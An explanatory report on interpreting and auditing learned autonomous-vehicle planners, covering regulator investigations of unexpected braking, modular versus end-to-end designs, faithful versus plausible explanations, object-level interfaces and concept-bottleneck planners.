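# Interpreting and auditing the learned decisions of autonomous vehicles

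## What a learned driving model does and what an explanation of it must show

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. More and more of its software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on recorded driving instead of programming rule by rule. The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. It outputs a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions for the next few seconds. Interpreting a learned planner means finding out why it produced one trajectory and not another, and auditing it means checking that explanation against evidence, usually after something has gone wrong. Both are difficult because the planner's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights that training has adjusted, and few of them mean anything on their own.

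### A car that brakes for no visible reason

In the winter of 2021–22, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received complaints about Tesla cars that slowed sharply on open roads while a driver-assistance function was on. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the middle of February. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA's summary closing the resulting investigation, reports that the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, at highway speed and with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator and carried on, and the agency found no collisions.

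An occupant of such a car needs to know within seconds whether the car has detected a hazard that they have not, and whether to take over. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites an experiment in which people given four seconds' warning reacted faster than people given seven, but took over less well. If an explanation arrives too late for one braking event, the occupant can still learn from it when to expect the next.

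An engineer has more time and data, and needs to know which component triggered the braking, what input it had received by then, and what change would stop the false alarms without making the car slower to brake for a real obstacle.

A crash investigator comes from outside the company, often months later, and has to establish what happened in one incident, whether the same software would do the same in other cars, and whether the manufacturer's repair worked. When NHTSA looked into hard braking by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, it sent 13 requests. Silicon UK's *US Regulator Asks For More Data In Zoox Self-Driving Probe* reports that they included the number of hard braking events the automated system had commanded, with and without a human supervisor on board, a timeline of each incident, and videos and graphical renderings.

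The Tesla case left many of an investigator's questions unanswered. NHTSA asked the company for data in 2022 and again in 2024. It found that some of the behaviour coincided with Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and noted two firmware updates aimed at the braking. Reports dropped to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. In June 2026 the agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and it named no cause. The fall in reports is rather weak evidence that the updates removed a cause, since NHTSA observed that complaints had also coincided with a recall and with press coverage.

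### From sensors to trajectory

What anyone could find out about such an event depends partly on how the driving system works. The traditional design is the modular stack, a chain of separate parts with defined outputs between them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes these parts in order. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. A localization step compares these data with a map to determine the car's position. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class, position and velocity, and marks out where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planning module uses the forecasts to produce a trajectory, which a control layer converts into steering, throttle and braking.

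Engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next. If the car braked for a truck that was not there, they can check whether the truck is in perception's object list, which tells them which module to examine next. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the modular design. However, Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that errors travel forward through the chain and accumulate, so a fault may become visible in a later module than the one where it began.

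An object-level planner keeps the perception half of this chain but replaces hand-written planning with a neural network. The network receives the detected objects, their motion and a map, and returns a trajectory. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) uses such a planner on a test vehicle from the robotaxi company Motional. The study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

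An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and acceleration, and engineers train it as a whole. Training propagates the error in the final output back through every layer and adjusts each one. As Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, the model first learns to copy human drivers, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. The intermediate layers learn to represent whatever helps with that task, which need not correspond to anything a person would name. Some end-to-end models produce no object list.

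Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, when one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The braking complaints of 2021 and 2022 therefore concerned the older software. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, calling that explicit, modular approach "so much easier to debug". That may well have been true for people inside the company, but NHTSA's summary still gives no cause for the braking.

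Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company, said in an interview cited by Understanding AI that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training, not an architecture. In Waymo's own system, for example, training signals pass through every part, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout so that other software can check the result. A separate onboard layer then checks every trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) justifies this layer by the risk of "black box failures" in systems that go straight from pixels to steering.

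The last design is the driving vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* includes images, an instruction in words, and the car's speed and other state. *F* is a large vision-language model that merges these inputs into one internal representation, and *H* is an action head that turns the representation into movement. The head may output the action as text, compute the numbers directly, choose among candidate trajectories, or refine random noise into a trajectory.

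Alpamayo, from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses the noise method. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, the model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It first writes a rationale, a text that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network then refines noise step by step into values for acceleration and curvature, which determine the trajectory. *VLADriveBench* (2026) states that this second network has access to the image features as well as the text. The images can therefore affect the trajectory without passing through the rationale. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia used reinforcement learning to try to make the rationale and the trajectory consistent.

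| Design | Input | Readable outputs on the way | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular stack | Sensor data and a map | Object list, forecasts, trajectory | Control commands |
| Object-level planner | Objects, their motion and a map | None, unless engineers add them | Trajectory |
| End-to-end model | Sensor data, sometimes with a map or route | From none to objects and scores | Trajectory or control commands |
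| Driving VLA | Camera images, recent motion, text | Rationale | Trajectory |

### Readable inputs and readable explanations

A readable input does not determine what vocabulary a model's explanation uses, so tidy inputs are a poor basis for ranking these designs. The taxonomy in Atakishiyev and colleagues could encourage such a ranking, because it counts "semantic inputs", whose every dimension has a concrete meaning, as a kind of explanation in its own right.

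A Motional test vehicle repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator concluded that the cone was the problem. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The planner worked from a readable list of objects, but the list did not show which of them, if any, had changed the output. A concept layer did help. Its units stand for named situations, and the decision must pass through it. Its display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although no such vehicle was there.

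*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a model with the opposite combination. It compresses camera images into a small set of learned tokens that have no assigned meaning. One part of the network then proposes candidate trajectories, and another scores them on readable qualities such as safety and efficiency. An engineer could see from these scores that a braking trajectory was chosen for its safety score, but not what in the image had made the other candidates look unsafe. Still, the scores use terms closer to ordinary speech than a table of coordinates does.

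Waymo's design falls between these. Its sensor encoder passes on both objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that one cannot simply list the variables that make a good driver. If that is right, a log of the detected objects may be accurate and still leave out part of what the planner used.

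### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is what a person is given as the reason for a decision, such as a sentence, a highlighted image or a named concept. Inspection means looking directly at a model's inputs, intermediate outputs and internal values, whether or not anyone has used them to explain a decision. An audit goes further and tests a claim about the system with evidence that someone else could check.

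An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. On Motional's test track, a safety driver arrived at an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. The vehicle consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver supposed that the planner was stopping for the cyclist. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the planner had in fact chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that an emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. Tomov, who works at Motional, adds that the vehicle as a whole did detect the cyclist. The planner's decisions did not depend on that detection.

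Everything the safety driver could see supported the wrong account, and the mistake mattered because the driver was relying on a planner that had not reacted. The case also shows that an explanation must name the component it describes, since even a perfectly faithful account of the planner would not have explained why this car stopped. NHTSA made a similar distinction in the Tesla case when it separated the reported braking from automatic emergency braking, which sounds and displays its own warnings.

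A faithful explanation can also be false about the road. Security researchers at McAfee once put a black sticker on a 35-mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues imagine a dashboard message for that moment, saying that the limit is 85 and the car is speeding up. The message would be faithful, but its content would be false, which would make it useful to a passenger who can see the sign.

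Written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to make plausible. Hu and colleagues present driving VLAs as more interpretable than models without language. In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe object to treating such text as interpretability at all, because a language model can always produce an understandable account that fails to reflect what the system did. Their objection is sound as a warning, but it takes an experiment to show whether it holds for a given model.

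### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

An after-the-fact method computes an explanation of a trained model's output without changing the model. A saliency map marks the pixels that an attribution method rates as most influential on the output. Other methods edit the scene. If deleting a pedestrian from the image changes the output from "stop" to "go", the pedestrian mattered. Because these methods don't require an interpretable model, Bellone and colleagues consider them practical for systems built for performance.

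A built-in explanation comes from the model itself. Atakishiyev and colleagues include attention maps and natural-language explanations in this category. That is too broad for an audit, because it includes a sentence that the model generates alongside its trajectory, even though the trajectory might have been the same without it. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls language "declarative" when it is not grounded in the driving system's intermediate outputs, and proposes aligning it with them. This prevents some fabrication, but a sentence can still describe the detected objects correctly and attribute the braking to the wrong one.

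The stronger property is that the model must use the explanation to reach its decision, so a different explanation would have led to different driving. Tomov claims this for the concept layer in Motional's planner. An after-the-fact method can also produce good evidence of faithfulness by changing something and observing the result. So whether an explanation is built in is a poor guide to whether it is faithful.

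### What an audit needs

Researchers have formalized the situation after a crash as the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that only an accurate log of the car's actions, each paired with an explanation, could help to find the cause. Such a log would probably not be enough, because the explanations might be plausible without being true, and the investigator would need a way to test them.

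An explanation of a driving decision begins with a record of the model's inputs, meaning the sensor data from before the event, the map, the route and any text. A video shows what a person could have seen, which is less than a planner with lidar and radar received. A rendering of the scene from the car's own object list would repeat any error in that list.

The record must identify the exact software version. Tesla released its two updates on unexpected braking in February and March 2022, so two identical cars could have behaved differently on the same road a few weeks apart. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, and Claims Journal (2025) reported that the recall covered software from before November 5, so whether a vehicle had the defect depended on its software version.

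An investigator also needs the intermediate outputs: the detected objects, the forecasts, the candidate trajectories with their scores, any rationale, and a record of which component gave the final command. Without that record, the cyclist case would have looked like normal planner behavior.

A counterfactual test checks a suspected cause by changing one thing in the input or inside the model and observing whether the decision changes, as the researchers did when they removed the cone. Nobody can restage a fatal crash like that, so the usual substitute is replay, running the same software version again on the recorded data. Replay requires some care with a model like Alpamayo, whose trajectories start from random noise. *VLADriveBench* fixed the random seed, then checked that an unaltered run gave the same trajectory twice. If an audit record lacks the seed, an investigator could be unable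 to tell the effect of a changed input from chance.

The Zoox investigation ended with a different kind of test, a comparison of two software versions. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox said its software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision" and presented data showing that the hard braking incidents had stopped after an update. The agency accepted this and closed the case. Such a comparison is good evidence that a repair worked, but it does not identify what in the old version's input triggered the braking.

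## Driving from objects and maps instead of raw sensor data

Zoox explained its hard braking by saying that the software may have wrongly expected a collision. If a system gives its planner a list of objects with their predicted paths, anyone with the log can check this kind of explanation, because the log records the predictions.

### What the object list contains and how engineers use it

For each object, the list usually gives a class (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a position and size, a heading, a velocity and one or more predicted paths. The map adds the lanes, and matching an object to a lane shows whether the object is in the car's way or only beside it. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional stack as having these readable results "by construction", so nobody has to extract them afterwards.

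Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a van doing 5. Four seconds before the impact, the van was 40 metres ahead. An engineer first works out from video and lidar what the van did, then reads the log in the order the data flowed. If the van is missing from the list of detected objects, or is listed at 12 metres per second, perception failed. At that false speed the cars were 13 seconds from contact instead of four, and gentle braking was a sensible response. If the van's entry is right but its predicted path turns off into a side street, the fault is in prediction. If both are right and the planned trajectory still runs into the van, the fault is in the planner.

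The engineer can also correct the entry and run the planner again. If the new trajectory stops in time, that confirms that the perception error caused the crash. If the car still hits the van, the error made no difference. This check is useful because detectors make errors constantly and most are harmless. Zeng and colleagues point out that the standard accuracy score for detectors gives every vehicle equal weight, although a nearby car that might cut in matters much more than a distant one. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes scoring detections by their influence on the planner instead.

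An object list also omits detections that the perception system scored below a confidence threshold, so the missing van may have been detected with low confidence and then dropped. Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) note in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* that companies add a second, fail-safe system to catch such mistakes, but that it is hard to decide which system to trust when the two disagree. An audit log therefore needs the discarded detections as well as the list. It also needs the list over time, since an object's class can keep changing, as it did in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

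### From thirteen numbers to a drawn scene

The smallest interface in the history of these designs is also the easiest to audit. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network on images from a racing game to output 13 numbers: the car's angle to the road, its distances to the lane markings, and its distances to the cars ahead in its own and the adjacent lanes. They called this "direct perception". It was meant as a middle way between parsing a whole scene, most of which has no bearing on the driving, and mapping an image straight to a steering angle. A short hand-written controller did the rest. Its steering command was

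steer = *C* × (angle − *d* / *w*)

where *d* is the distance from the lane's center line, *w* is the road width and *C* is a coefficient that depends on driving conditions. Anyone with the logged numbers can recompute the command and see which of them produced it.

The car drove in the game without collisions, while a network that mapped images directly to steering frequently hit the car in front. But the 13 numbers describe little beyond a highway, and leave out pedestrians, traffic lights, junctions and the road behind. After overtaking, the controller waited for a timer to run out and then assumed that the slower car was out of the way.

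Three years later, researchers at Waymo replaced the controller with a neural network in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). A conventional perception system draws the scene from above as a set of simple pictures, each covering 80 by 80 metres, so a person can look at everything the network receives. The pictures show the road map, the state of the traffic lights over the last second, speed limits, the intended route, the car's own outline, boxes for all moving objects, and a trail of the car's past positions. The network turns these into a trajectory of ten points, 0.2 seconds apart.

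The first serious objection to object-level designs is that the planner is still a neural network, so readable inputs don't show which information it uses. Bansal and colleagues describe how including the car's past positions in the input can spoil the training. Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network can learn to stop when the past positions show that the car is already slowing. Once the network drives the car itself, nothing starts the slowing, and the car never stops. To prevent this, the researchers erased the past positions from half of the training examples. The planner at Motional that did not react to a cyclist the vehicle had detected is a later case of the same general problem.

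A readable input makes tests easier to run. Bansal and colleagues ran their final model in 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop signs drawn in, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly every time. They could remove a sign or vehicle by leaving it out of the drawing, whereas the same test on a camera model would have required editing video. The stop-sign test showed that the network had learned to respond to stop signs, but not that it always would, because 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

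### Cost maps and the first side outputs

Uber's Neural Motion Planner, presented in 2019, went back to raw lidar data plus a map. For each moment *t* of the next three seconds, its network produces a top-down grid of costs, *c*ᵗ, in which a high value marks a bad place for the car to be. The planner samples many trajectories that the car could physically follow, adds up the costs at each one's positions *s*ᵗ, and takes the cheapest:

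*s*\* = argmin Σₜ *c*ᵗ(*s*ᵗ)

An engineer can display the grid and see that the model assigned a high cost to the space beside a parked car, but not why. Zeng and colleagues also built a version with a hand-written cost, computed from the detected objects and their forecasts. Within three seconds, 2.21 percent of its planned trajectories overlapped with another vehicle, compared with 0.78 percent for the learned cost. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a readable rule and a learned one, though the readable rule was crude. It assigned 0 to road the car could take, 255 to anything inside an object's box, and 100 to everywhere else.

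The same network also detects vehicles and predicts their paths, and Zeng and colleagues present these outputs as the source of its interpretability. They come from a separate branch, which shares its early layers with the branch that computes the cost grid, but the cost branch does not use the detections. Within a year, Sadat and colleagues, most of them from the same Uber group, noted that the planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts".

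Their own planner, P3, removes that possibility. Its network predicts a grid of probabilities that each patch of ground will contain a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, at half-second steps up to five seconds ahead. There is no threshold, so weak detections stay in, and there are extra layers for road users who may be hidden from view. The safety cost of a trajectory τ is then

*f*(τ) = Σₜ Σ_c [ *w*_c · *o*_c(τ, *t*, 0) + *w*_cv · *o*_c(τ, *t*, λ) · *v*(τ, *t*) ]

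Here *o*_c(τ, *t*, λ) is the highest probability of an object of class *c* anywhere under the car's outline at time *t*, with the outline widened by a margin λ. The car's speed is *v*, and the weights *w* are learned. The first term penalizes driving into a space that is probably occupied, and the second penalizes passing close to one at speed. Further terms cover comfort, traffic rules and progress along the route. Lidar data can affect the choice of trajectory only through the grid, so an engineer can find the patch, class and moment that caused a trajectory to be heavily penalized. The grid does not separate individuals, so it can show that a pedestrian is probably in a given patch but not which pedestrian, and it does not explain why the network assigned that probability.

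### Joint training and outputs that can be switched off

By 2023 researchers were training models on all of these tasks together. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presents UniAD, a single network that combines tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning. UniAD converts camera images into a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid of learned numbers laid out over the ground. Each module then extracts relevant information from this grid into vectors called queries, roughly one for each tracked object or piece of road. UniAD can display boxes, lanes and forecasts, but its modules pass on the queries, which contain more information than the boxes decoded from them.

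The planner starts from the query that represents the car itself, adds a command such as "turn left", uses the feature map again and produces a trajectory. A final optimization step then pushes the trajectory away from places that the occupancy module has marked as occupied. This is the only step where a readable output directly affects the trajectory.

The supplement to the UniAD paper includes scenes in which tracking missed an object but the planned path was still reasonable. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage because later stages can recover from earlier errors. That recovery helps passengers, but it is less welcome to an investigator, who would conclude that the planner had information missing from the object list.

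In *PARA-Drive*, Nvidia researchers Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) tested the connections between UniAD's modules one by one. When they removed the final occupancy step, the average collision rate fell from 0.40 to 0.16 percent and the planned paths came closer to those of human drivers. With the step in place, paths tended to zigzag near groups of objects. Hu and colleagues had found instead that adding the step reduced collisions at three seconds from 1.39 to 1.05 percent. The corrected scoring in *PARA-Drive* is probably the better guide, because the older scoring registered collisions in 0.38 percent of the human drivers' own recorded trajectories. If so, the occupancy step, the only place where a displayed output definitely changed UniAD's path, made that path worse.

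PARA-Drive has no such step. Its planner reads the feature map, the command and optionally the car's own motion, while the mapping, forecasting and occupancy modules run beside it. Engineers can turn those modules off without stopping the planner, which makes the system nearly three times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues say that this does not compromise interpretability, since the modules can run whenever someone wants a display or a safety check. The modules can still show what the system perceives and predicts, but this may not explain why the planner chose a trajectory, because the planner does not need their output, whereas ChauffeurNet planned from its drawings.

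| System | What the planner reads | Readable outputs | Must the decision pass through them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDriving (2015) | 13 numbers and the car's speed | The 13 numbers | Yes |
| ChauffeurNet (2018) | Drawn top-down pictures | The pictures | Yes |
| Neural Motion Planner (2019) | Cost grids | Cost grids, vehicles, forecasts | Through the cost grids only |
| P3 (2020) | Occupancy grid, map, route, traffic lights | Occupancy grid, separate cost terms | Yes |
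| UniAD (2023) | Queries and feature map | Objects, lanes, forecasts, occupancy | Through occupancy, in a final correction |
| PARA-Drive (2024) | Feature map | Objects, lanes, forecasts, occupancy | No |

### Testing whether the planner uses what the screen shows

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) repeats the common view that auxiliary outputs such as segmentation and depth make end-to-end learning easier to interpret. The easiest way to test whether these outputs explain a particular decision is to check the architecture. If an output does not feed into the trajectory, as in PARA-Drive, it did not cause the decision. It may still be informative, because it comes from the same feature map as the plan. If a pedestrian appears on the display, the pedestrian was represented somewhere in the map that the planner could read, but the planner may not have used that part.

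If a planner uses information about individual objects, an engineer can run a counterfactual test by deleting or moving one of them. This is straightforward with ChauffeurNet because a road without that car is an ordinary input. In UniAD, erasing the displayed box would do nothing because the planner never receives the box. The engineer has to change the query that produced it, and a query edited by hand may be unlike any the network processed in training. If the trajectory then changes, the cause could be the unusual query rather than the missing car.

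Auditors can also study the system's natural mistakes by collecting moments when the display was wrong and checking whether the car drove according to the display or the actual road. If the display omits a parked truck and the trajectory goes around it anyway, the planner had another source of information. A few hundred such cases would give a rate, which the single scenes in a supplement cannot. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a related measure for PlanT, a 2022 planner that takes objects as input. It scores how well PlanT concentrates on the objects most critical to safe driving.

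### What the interface leaves out

Any list of fields discards information, and *PARA-Drive* measures how much. Weng and colleagues replaced the planner's feature map with various other inputs and scored the results by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of the planned and the human trajectory.

| What the planner received | ADE (metres) | Average collision rate |
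|---|---|---|
| Command only | 4.66 | 5.88% |
| Command and boxes of moving objects | 1.10 | 0.97% |
| Command and the queries behind those boxes | 0.54 | 0.14% |
| Full system with feature map | 0.53 | 0.13% |

Reducing the queries to boxes doubled the error and multiplied collisions by seven. But this result overstates the case against object-level planners, because a real one would also have a map, and the planner with boxes had none. The queries may well have carried information about the road that the boxes lacked. The test was also open-loop, meaning the researchers compared planned paths with recorded driving and never let the model steer. Bansal and colleagues had already shown that such tests can mislead. Their simplest model had smaller open-loop errors than their final one but drove far worse.

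Some small design decisions lose information in ways that may go unnoticed until an investigation. ChauffeurNet's pictures use the same dark shade for a green traffic light and for a light whose state is unknown, so neither the network nor someone who has only the pictures can tell the two apart.

Suppose, for example, that the light is green and an officer at the edge of the junction raises a palm to stop the traffic. ChauffeurNet's input shows the officer as a stationary box among the moving objects. If the officer instead waves the traffic through from the same spot, that box and all the other input pictures stay the same. The network therefore returns the same trajectory in both scenes, so if it stopped for the palm, it would also stop for the wave.

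Afterwards the investigator goes through the log, as in the case of the van. Perception correctly recorded a stationary pedestrian beside the lane, and prediction correctly had that pedestrian staying put. Given those inputs, the planner was right to drive through the green light, since nobody was in the way. Every module worked correctly, yet the car disobeyed a police order to stop. The error was in the choice of fields, which was made long before the drive, and it can be seen only in the video.

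Engineers could add a field for hand signals, which would work if they labeled enough gestures for the perception system to learn them. But there would still be no field for things they hadn't anticipated, such as a handwritten "road closed" sign. Waymo's learned embeddings are a more general fix, since a raised palm can influence the car through them without having its own field, but the object log still would not show the palm. The same is true of a model that works from camera images.

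### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent models differ widely in how they use object outputs. In *DriveTransformer* (2025), the queries for planning and for the other tasks exchange information in every block of the network, and all of them also read the sensor features directly. A detected object can therefore affect the plan, but so can anything else in the image. *Perception in Plan* (2025) partly reverses the usual order of perception before planning. Points along candidate trajectories guide where the network gathers information from the scene, and the network repeats this step as the trajectory grows. If such a model fails to register a pedestrian, this could be because no candidate trajectory led that way, so an auditor can't cleanly attribute the failure to either perception or planning.

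*BeyondSight* (2026) represents road users as explicit objects. Its planning module stores the 50 top-ranked ones over four frames, so that one who disappears behind a truck isn't immediately dropped. An investigator would need that stored list because the model may be reacting to someone no camera currently shows.

Other systems no longer produce perception outputs in the car at all. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, use perception networks only as teachers during training. A segmentation network helps the model discard irrelevant background, and an object detector helps it represent similar traffic scenes in similar ways. The method raised the score of DrivoR, the register-based model, by 1.4 points on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. *GGDriver* (2026) goes further and plans without perception labels even in training. According to its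 survey of the field, UniAD, PARA-Drive and many of their successors depend on such labels, which are expensive. Cost and speed favor this approach, regardless of whether the outputs would be useful after a crash.

### What the companies hold

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues at Waymo argued for giving the planner drawn pictures of the scene as input. The same pictures can come from a simulator or from real driving logs, so engineers can test the planner thoroughly before it controls a car. They added that the whole system could still be trained together, from sensors to controls. The design that Waymo described in 2025 is trained this way and keeps structured outputs for its onboard check.

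Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, depends on structure even more. Its 2017 safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, uses the speeds of two cars, their braking limits and a response time to calculate the minimum distance between them. Applying that rule requires explicit positions and speeds for other road users.

Waabi, a self-driving truck company, continues Uber's work. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, is the last author of both Uber papers. The company calls its system end-to-end but interpretable and verifiable. In support of that description, it has published further research on occupancy, including a 2023 model that a planner can query about any point in space and time.

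Nvidia's position has changed with its models. Weng and colleagues accept that plain end-to-end planners have problems with interpretability and verification, and their planner can produce structured outputs on request. A safety check based on those outputs would be useful but not independent, because a mistake in the shared feature map would reach both the planner and the check. Alpamayo, Nvidia's later driving VLA, produces a written rationale.

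Tesla and Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software, rely least on a fixed interface. In the UniAD paper, Hu and colleagues listed Tesla, Mobileye and Nvidia as companies using one shared network with separate outputs for each task. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the single network the company now uses can still produce outputs such as occupancy for engineers to inspect. Wayve has argued since 2021 for learning the whole driving task from data, and its main published work on explanation is a set of models that comment on the driving in words.

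The value of structured output to an audit depends mainly on whether anything in the car acts on it. At Waymo a check does, and Mobileye's rule requires such a check. If only engineers look at the output, it may be wrong for months without affecting any drive, so it gives little evidence about those drives.

### The supposed price of interpretability

Atakishiyev and colleagues report that the automotive community generally sees a "safety-explainability trade-off", in which modular systems are easier to explain and end-to-end systems perform better. Bellone and colleagues would rather balance the two than treat them as opposites, for example by using readable rules for lane changes and neural networks for perception.

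*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* provides a limited counterexample to a strict trade-off between interpretability and driving performance. It adds a training term that pushes internal feature maps to respond to different regions of the image, and the more interpretable model also committed fewer infractions in the CARLA simulator. The counterexample is limited because "interpretable" here means that the feature maps are distinct and localized, and the extra term may have improved the driving simply by reducing redundancy among the features.

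Much of the disagreement comes from conflating training a model to produce readable outputs with requiring it to base its decisions only on those outputs. Training for readable outputs seems to do little harm to driving performance and sometimes improves it. UniAD had a collision rate of 0.77 percent when trained on planning alone and 0.43 percent with all the tasks connected. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), the planner TransFuser scored 83.6 with perception training and 82.6 without.

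The benefit is not reliable. Zeng and colleagues credit detection training with safer planning, but their main comparison also adds a penalty for breaking traffic rules. When neither model had that penalty, the collision rates were 1.40 percent with detection training and 1.42 percent without it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on PARA-Drive's design but drops the extra tasks, because in initial closed-loop tests, where the model does the driving, they slowed the system down and brought no demonstrable improvement.

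Forcing the decision through a readable output can reduce driving performance, by an amount that depends on how much information the output can hold. In Weng and colleagues' test, planning from boxes without a map reduced performance considerably. P3's planner, which gets information about other road users only from the occupancy grid, imitated human drivers more closely and had much lower collision rates than the planners Sadat and colleagues compared it with. Those planners date from 2020 or earlier, so the result does not show how such a planner would compare with the models of 2026.

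## Planners that decide through named concepts

P3's occupancy grid shows where the planner expects other road users to be, but a person still has to work out from its probabilities why the car stopped. A concept layer should make it possible to explain the stop in a few words, because the decision passes through units that engineers have trained to respond to named situations. If the training succeeds, a driver can read "approaching stopped vehicle: 80 percent", which is the same value that caused the car to brake.

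### How a concept bottleneck works

Models that first predict named attributes and then the answer go back to at least 2009. Koh and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, *g*, turns the input *x* into a score for each concept, such as "bone spurs present" for an X-ray. Another network, *f*, predicts the output from those scores alone, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)).

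The training data need labels for the concepts as well as for the output. Engineers can train *g* first and *f* afterwards, or train both together on a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = *L*_task + λ · *L*_concept

A small λ makes the concept labels count for less, which leaves the units freer to drift away from their names.

The design lets people intervene. A radiologist who notices a bone spur that the model missed can set that score to 1, and *f* recomputes the prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats this as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. If correct concept values don't improve the predictions, the model is displaying the scores without using them correctly. The test becomes hard to interpret when *f* also receives the image because, as Koh and colleagues noted, nobody can then change one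 concept in isolation.

### CW-Net inside Motional's planner

Kenny and colleagues added a concept layer to an object-level planner that they had trained on 80 hours of expert driving. A generator *G* proposes 146 candidate trajectories. A hand-written procedure produces 143 of them by drawing smooth paths to points along the route, and a network pretrained to forecast traffic produces the other three. One encoder condenses the scene into a vector *h*. Another, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate τ into another vector of learned numbers. In the original planner, a reward layer *R* turned this vector into a score for how human-like the candidate was, and the car followed the highest-scoring candidate.

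The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) replaces *R* with two parts. A classifier *C* scores the named concepts for each candidate, and a new reward layer *R*′ computes the reward from those scores:

*r*′ = *R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, τ)))

The rest of the planner is unchanged. *C* learns from labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle", *R*′ learns to pick the trajectory that the original planner would pick, and the two errors have equal weight. One version has eight concepts and 500,000 training scenarios. Three concepts describe direction (left, right, straight) and two describe speed (stop, slow). The others are "intersection", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to another vehicle", which means within three metres. A larger version has 3 million scenarios and ten concepts, including pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. MIT News reports 130 million training examples, but the figures in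 *Nature* imply 73 million for the smaller dataset and 438 million for the larger, counting every candidate trajectory.

An invented example with two concepts shows how a score can decide the driving. Suppose that *r*′ = −3 × (approaching stopped vehicle) − 1 × (stop), and that the planner has two candidates:

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Stop | Reward *r*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
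| Brake to a halt | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 |

The car carries on. If the "approaching stopped vehicle" score for carrying on rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the reward for carrying on drops to −1.9 and the car brakes. The decision changes at a score of about 0.37. An engineer with the log can set the score back to 0.2 and confirm that the car would have carried on. The real *R*′ is a small neural network, so the effect of one concept depends on the others, but the same test works.

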